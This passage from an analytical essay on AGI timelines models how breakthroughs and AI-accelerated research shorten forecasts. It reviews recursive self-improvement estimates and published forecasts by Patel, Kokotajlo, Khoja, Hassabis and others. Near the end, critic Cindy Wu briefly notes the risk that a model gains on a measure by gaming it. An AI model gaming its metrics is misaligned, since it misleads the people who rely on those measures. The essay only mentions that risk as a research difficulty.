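A breakthrough closes one gap and suggests that the remaining gaps may be easier than forecasters thought. Suppose there are three parallel gaps, and a forecaster gives equal odds to a fast world, where each gap takes two years on average to close, and a slow world, where each takes eight. The expected wait for AGI is 3.7 years in the fast world and 14.7 in the slow one, for an average of 9.2.

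Exactly one gap closes during the next year. This is more likely in the fast world, so the forecaster should raise that world's probability to 61%. The expected wait for the other two gaps to close is then 6.5 years. It would have been 7.5 years had the probability not changed, so the evidence about pace shortens the expected wait by another year.

Someone who shortens a timeline after every breakthrough should also lengthen it after a year without one. If all three gaps stay open for a year, the probability of the fast world falls to 25%, and the expected wait rises from 9.2 years to 12.

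Evidence about the pace of AI progress can move a forecast even when no gap has closed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI help were as useful as having Anthropic's staff do everything four times faster, AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast. The author's median wait for an automated coder would then fall from four years to about 1.3, though he thinks AI help is very unlikely to be that useful.

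A constant 1.75-fold speed-up would only reduce four years to 2.3. The extra year has to come from something else, such as expecting the speed-up to grow or concluding that current models are closer to automated coding than they seemed.

### When a breakthrough speeds up research

If a breakthrough makes researchers more productive, the remaining gaps close sooner too. Suppose it multiplies the speed of work on every other gap by *s*. With *n* parallel gaps, the total saving is

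$$m\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right) - \frac{m}{s}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

The first part is the original wait, and the second is the wait for the remaining gaps divided by the research speed-up. If there was only one gap, the second part is zero. The table gives the saving in years, again assuming an illustrative mean of four years per gap.

| Research speed afterwards | One gap | Three gaps | Five gaps |
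|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10% faster | 4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% faster | 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Twice as fast | 4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

If a breakthrough does not speed up the remaining research, it saves less time when there are more gaps. If it speeds up that research by 50%, it saves slightly more time with five gaps than with three, because more work remains to accelerate. With five gaps, a speed-up of only 11% saves as much time as closing the gap itself. A breakthrough that is not on the binding constraint could therefore still shorten a timeline considerably if it made AI a better researcher.

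### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues study when this process could keep accelerating by itself. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more useful research, and that research produces better algorithms. The researchers call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. In simplified form, their condition is

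$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of ability on research} \times \text{effect of algorithms on ability} > 1$$

The return to research is how much better algorithms get when research effort rises. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold per year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to 1. They use Epoch's index to estimate how algorithms affect ability, and doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on that index. With those two values, the loop sustains itself if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

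To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no benefit at the time of the first model and made them four times as productive by the time of the second, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. That is a gain of about 9% per point, below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, so the real effect may be weaker.

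At 9% per point, each round of the feedback loop adds about 56% as much as the previous one. A permanent 10% rise in research productivity leads to a further rise of nearly 6%, then 3%, and so on, bringing the total to about 24%. The loop would fade out but still more than double the original effect, so a forecaster who ignores feedback because it isn't self-sustaining would underestimate the breakthrough.

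Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply only about 1.8 times. Much of the difference could come from how much AI helps researchers. In their formula, Naam's range would correspond to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points, instead of fourfold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold per year. If research inputs still grew threefold per year, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But if research inputs now grow fivefold per year while algorithms improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. Inputs could be growing that fast, because OpenAI reported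 in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and says that a long, rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The evidence that the loop is below the threshold is therefore weak, although AI can speed up its own development even below the threshold.

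METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is more direct evidence of this. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times. She also reports METR's view that a large research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it had lasted so long. A lasting speed-up is what we would expect from feedback, although outsiders can't see most of METR's strongest evidence.

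The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. If research productivity really doubled while the models gained fewer than about 4.5 points, the effect would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold. But people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help, and faster individual work does not speed up a laboratory by the same amount when everyone is waiting for the same chips.

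### Why acceleration may stop

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research more than others, which could produce growth spurts that end at the next bottleneck. Suppose training depends on two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it free cuts the total by only 50%, and any further reduction has to come from the other step.

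AI may also use up the easiest improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. The robot fills many baskets at first but doesn't make the highest apples any easier to pick. Early gains from agents may therefore overstate how quickly they would close a hard gap.

According to the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the central question is whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think AI research ideas are probably getting harder to find, since each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. Patel replies that AI research, like mathematics, has results that software can check, and models recently became very good at mathematics. He estimates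 that an automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work per week as a person, because it would work about ten times faster and never stop.

Fifty times as much work doesn't necessarily produce 50 times as many breakthroughs. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but does much less to make harder problems solvable. He leaves open whether large groups of agents could produce new concepts, and admits that there is little experimental evidence.

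Each round of the loop also takes time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the time needed to build each new generation of AI. If experiments and training took at least six months per generation, five generations would take at least two and a half years, however good the ideas were.

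CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow Anthropic's progress over the next year. But faster progress on the company's index may not help close a gap that the index hardly measures, such as research judgement, any sooner.

In the three-gap example, suppose a breakthrough closes one gap and doubles the speed of research on only one of the other two. It saves 2.7 years in total, compared with 4.3 if it speeds up both and 1.3 if it speeds up neither. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could well accelerate narrow, checkable work first. But they add that a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from few examples and update their weights after release, which would help close several of the named gaps at once.

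## What published forecasts assume about the missing abilities

Forecasters rarely publish calculations like these, but a date for AGI always depends on some assumption about the missing abilities. Some forecasters estimate a separate date for each ability. Others extend a trend and assume that the abilities will arrive along the way. Many of the best-known dates are overall judgements that appear beside a list of missing abilities but aren't calculated from it. Two people can therefore name the same year for different reasons, and a breakthrough may change one person's forecast but not the other's.

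### Dates for separate gaps

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel made two forecasts that he would bet on at even odds. The first is that by 2028 AI will do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. The second is that by 2032 AI will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would know his channel and his preferences as well as a human editor.

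He based both dates on the history of OpenAI's GPT models. Computer use seemed to him to be at the stage language had reached with GPT-2, and getting from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took four years. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, but he thought seven years was a long time, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. These comparisons are loose, and they use a technology that succeeded, so they don't show how often researchers look for a method and fail to find one.

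Patel also thought the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would fall sharply after 2030, when companies could no longer increase training compute so fast. If AGI did not arrive this decade, he thought the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

In his article with Hiscott, Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% under the psychometric definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Each ability is worth ten points, so such a model would need more than five out of ten for memory storage, where GPT-5 got zero. His forecast therefore assumes at least an even chance of major progress on continual learning by the end of 2028.

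That is four years before Patel's date, but both forecasts could be right. Khoja's tests measure whether a system remembers a story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, which is much easier than learning an editor's job over six months.

Khoja's figures imply about a 20% chance per year that AGI arrives, until the end of 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then, the chance rises to about 37% in each of the next two years. In a later note, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the same dates, but he did not bring them forward. That makes sense if he had already expected steady progress on most gaps and was still waiting for the breakthrough on memory.

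In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Yarrow Bouchard wants forecasters to estimate a date for closing each gap, and suggests first checking how long researchers have worked on it. Bouchard notes that papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning go back to the early 1990s. Bouchard's own list, in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, has six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000.

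Splitting AGI into separate problems can produce a very low probability even when no single problem looks hopeless. If a forecaster gives each of six problems a 32% chance of being solved by 2032 and treats them as independent, the chance of solving all six is about 0.1%. If one advance would solve all six, the chance is 32%. Bouchard doesn't say the estimate came from multiplying probabilities, but anyone who adopts the proposal should also ask forecasters how the problems are related. Bouchard also claimed in November 2025 that language models had made no progress on any of the six, which is hard to defend now that Astra can work out unfamiliar games in about as many moves as a person.

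### Forecasts that extend a trend

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. The group's main milestone is the automated coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

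The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. The group chose the horizon such a coder would need, then estimated how much more computing and algorithmic progress it would take to reach that horizon. The published method doesn't give memory or judgement separate dates. If a coding task that takes a person a year requires better memory, the method assumes that better memory will arrive by the time models can do such tasks.

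In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He had cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons from 5.5 months to four after METR published new data. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

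The table uses a simplified calculation to show how much the last two changes matter. It starts from the 80% horizon of 27 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, counts a working year as 2,000 hours, and assumes a constant doubling time.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| One working year | Mid-2031 | Late 2029 |

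Cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by six to nine months. Using the faster doubling time brings it forward by 18 to 21 months, so the date depends more on the estimated trend than on the estimated job requirement.

Kokotajlo's own medians were at least a year and a half earlier than the corresponding dates in the table, so steady doubling alone can't explain them. The model also allows horizons to grow faster than a steady exponential. Lifland and colleagues admit that people disagree strongly about how much faster, and that this disagreement can produce vastly different predictions. They also say it is unclear what horizon would be long enough for an automated coder, or whether any would be. If the job requires an ability that METR's tasks don't test, a model could do longer and longer tasks without ever being able to replace the engineers.

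In August, the group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their software engineers. The second method extrapolates the growth in the extra speed engineers get from AI. If they work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra speed is 0.5, and three doublings would bring it to 4, making them five times as fast. This method has an advantage over benchmarks, because engineers should gain less speed from an agent if poor memory makes it less useful at work. The new methods shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

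A larger change came in November, after METR's review of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

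The group's reason was METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. By its calculation, that speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, but thought these were unlikely to change the conclusion.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that, on other measures, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to about 75%. The November forecast therefore relies heavily on one estimate of research speed.

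Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) describes two objections to that estimate from sceptics, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind speaking for themselves. The sceptics say that Anthropic's redactions make the evidence hard to check, and that the company's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR had already ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

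Naam thinks such forecasts exaggerate how well AI handles real work. He relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google because, he says, Anthropic has not published data of the same quality, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

### Whether coding or learning comes first

Kokotajlo and Patel's only serious disagreement was about when AI would be capable of continual learning, or learning on the job, which Kokotajlo expected by the end of 2028 and Patel by 2032. In a reply beneath Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo said he expected a superhuman coder in early 2028 and thought this roughly matched Patel's forecast for when AI could do taxes.

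Kokotajlo thought automated coding would speed up AI research, and that research would speed up further as AI took over the rest of it. A method for continual learning that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would arrive in 2028 instead. Patel thought a system would need to learn like a person before it could produce anything like an intelligence explosion, and in December he called the opposite order very implausible.

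Their assumptions about order can account for the whole four-year difference only if AI speeds up research a lot. Suppose that at the start of 2028, continual learning is still five years away at the normal pace of research. Without help from AI, it arrives at the end of 2032, as Patel expected. It arrives by the end of 2028 only if research runs five times as fast for the whole year. At three times the normal pace, it would arrive in about August 2029, and at 1.7 times, near the end of 2030.

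Greenblatt accepts Kokotajlo's order of events but not his date. In his own reply to the essay, Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning efficiently on the job, but his median for when things would start "going crazy" was about 2032.

Patel moved towards Kokotajlo's view during 2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he still argued that what a model learned on the job had to go back into its weights, but he accepted that better coding could help AIs learn to use computers. A thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would block them. If coding agents could build accurate copies of popular websites, other agents could practise on those copies as often as needed. He thought this wouldn't work for winning elections or building a business, since nobody can rerun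 those a thousand times.

By 13 November, Patel had changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He says AI as good as the best human AI researchers could come within a couple of years, or even a couple of months.

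Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2024, models struggled with high school math competitions, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions. He replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the weakness matters less in AI research, because a laboratory mainly wants a method that trains better models, whether or not it leads to deeper theory.

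Patel still doesn't think AI has learned to learn on the job. On 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that GPT-6 can solve prize problems but can't be his video editor. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as the field made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He also expects AI to be as general as people within a year of that research taking off. In 2025, he assumed AI needed human-like learning first, but he now expects AI research to produce it. That change in the assumed order moved his forecast date, even though he thought AI still lacked the ability.

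One of his critics, Cindy Wu, argues that he skips the hardest part, which is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can improve on without gaming it. Patel suggests several measures, such as how quickly a system masters a new video game, or whether one trained only on pre-1700 text could work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed for one task often help with others, as the Transformer did after researchers invented it for translation. The video game would test fast learning, but neither example tests whether an AI gets better at the same job over six months.

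### What would follow a breakthrough in learning

In June 2025, Patel expected a sharp jump in AI's economic value once models could learn on the job. Copies of a model could work in different jobs and pool what they learned. A thousand copies working for a month would together gain about 83 years of experience. One AI could in effect learn every job in the economy, and Patel thought it might quickly become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms.

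Patel's December essay describes a slower process. He expected that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. That would put it between 2031 and 2036, a range that includes his earlier date of 2032. He thought the first company to make progress would not dominate the market, because rivals would see how the feature worked and copy it.

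He also expected each additional copy to contribute less. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, but the millionth might see almost nothing new. This weakens his earlier argument that pooled experience could quickly produce superintelligence, at least if the copies do similar work. Copies that do very different jobs would learn more from one another, but their lessons might also be harder to combine in a single set of weights.

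In his reply to the June essay, Greenblatt also said that a breakthrough might not lead to superintelligence so quickly if learning efficiently from a few examples takes a very large amount of computing. For example, if learning from one day's work took as much computing as running the model for a thousand days, a company could do it for only a few copies of the model. It could still share what those copies learned with the others, but the number of jobs the model could learn at once would depend on how many chips the company had.

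### Dates based on overall judgement

Hassabis has given several AGI dates since January 2025. The first in the table below comes from Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, an interview in which Hassabis also listed the missing abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives the December forecast and the latest one, which comes from a profile in The Wall Street Journal. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the two in between.

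| When | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| About May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 or 2029 |

The exact sequence of Hassabis's forecasts is uncertain. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that the profile gives his forecast from earlier in 2026 as three to five years, while other outlets report longer ones. Based on the dates in the table, the midpoint of his forecast moved about five years closer between January and October 2026, but this only returned it to the early part of the range he gave in January 2025.

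Hassabis moved his date for AGI, but apparently not because any of the missing abilities had been achieved. In January 2026, he said in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs and that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". In April, he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress in autonomous agents. Hassabis also said he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, so his statements may not be purely forecasts.

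Hassabis's definition of AGI is also demanding, covering every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity to produce a new theory of physics. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes one test he proposes, in which an AI would have to make Einstein's 1905 discoveries using only what people knew in 1901. Marcus shares the definition but prefers the January forecast, and says AGI won't arrive this decade.

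Karpathy's estimate that AGI is a decade away comes from an October 2025 interview that Patel published under the tagline "The problems are tractable, but they're still difficult". Two months later, Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents. That was progress on one of the weaknesses he had named, but only in programming. His complaint about continual learning was separate, so his change of mind is not a new AGI forecast.

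A forecaster can also expect several gaps to close soon and still have a long timeline. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher. Kokotajlo thinks there is more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

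Yet Erdil expects that by 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Such progress would narrow the gap between AI and people on unfamiliar problems and physical work, two weaknesses that sceptics often name. Erdil already expects this progress and still puts full automation 13 years later, so seeing it happen would give him little reason to change his date.
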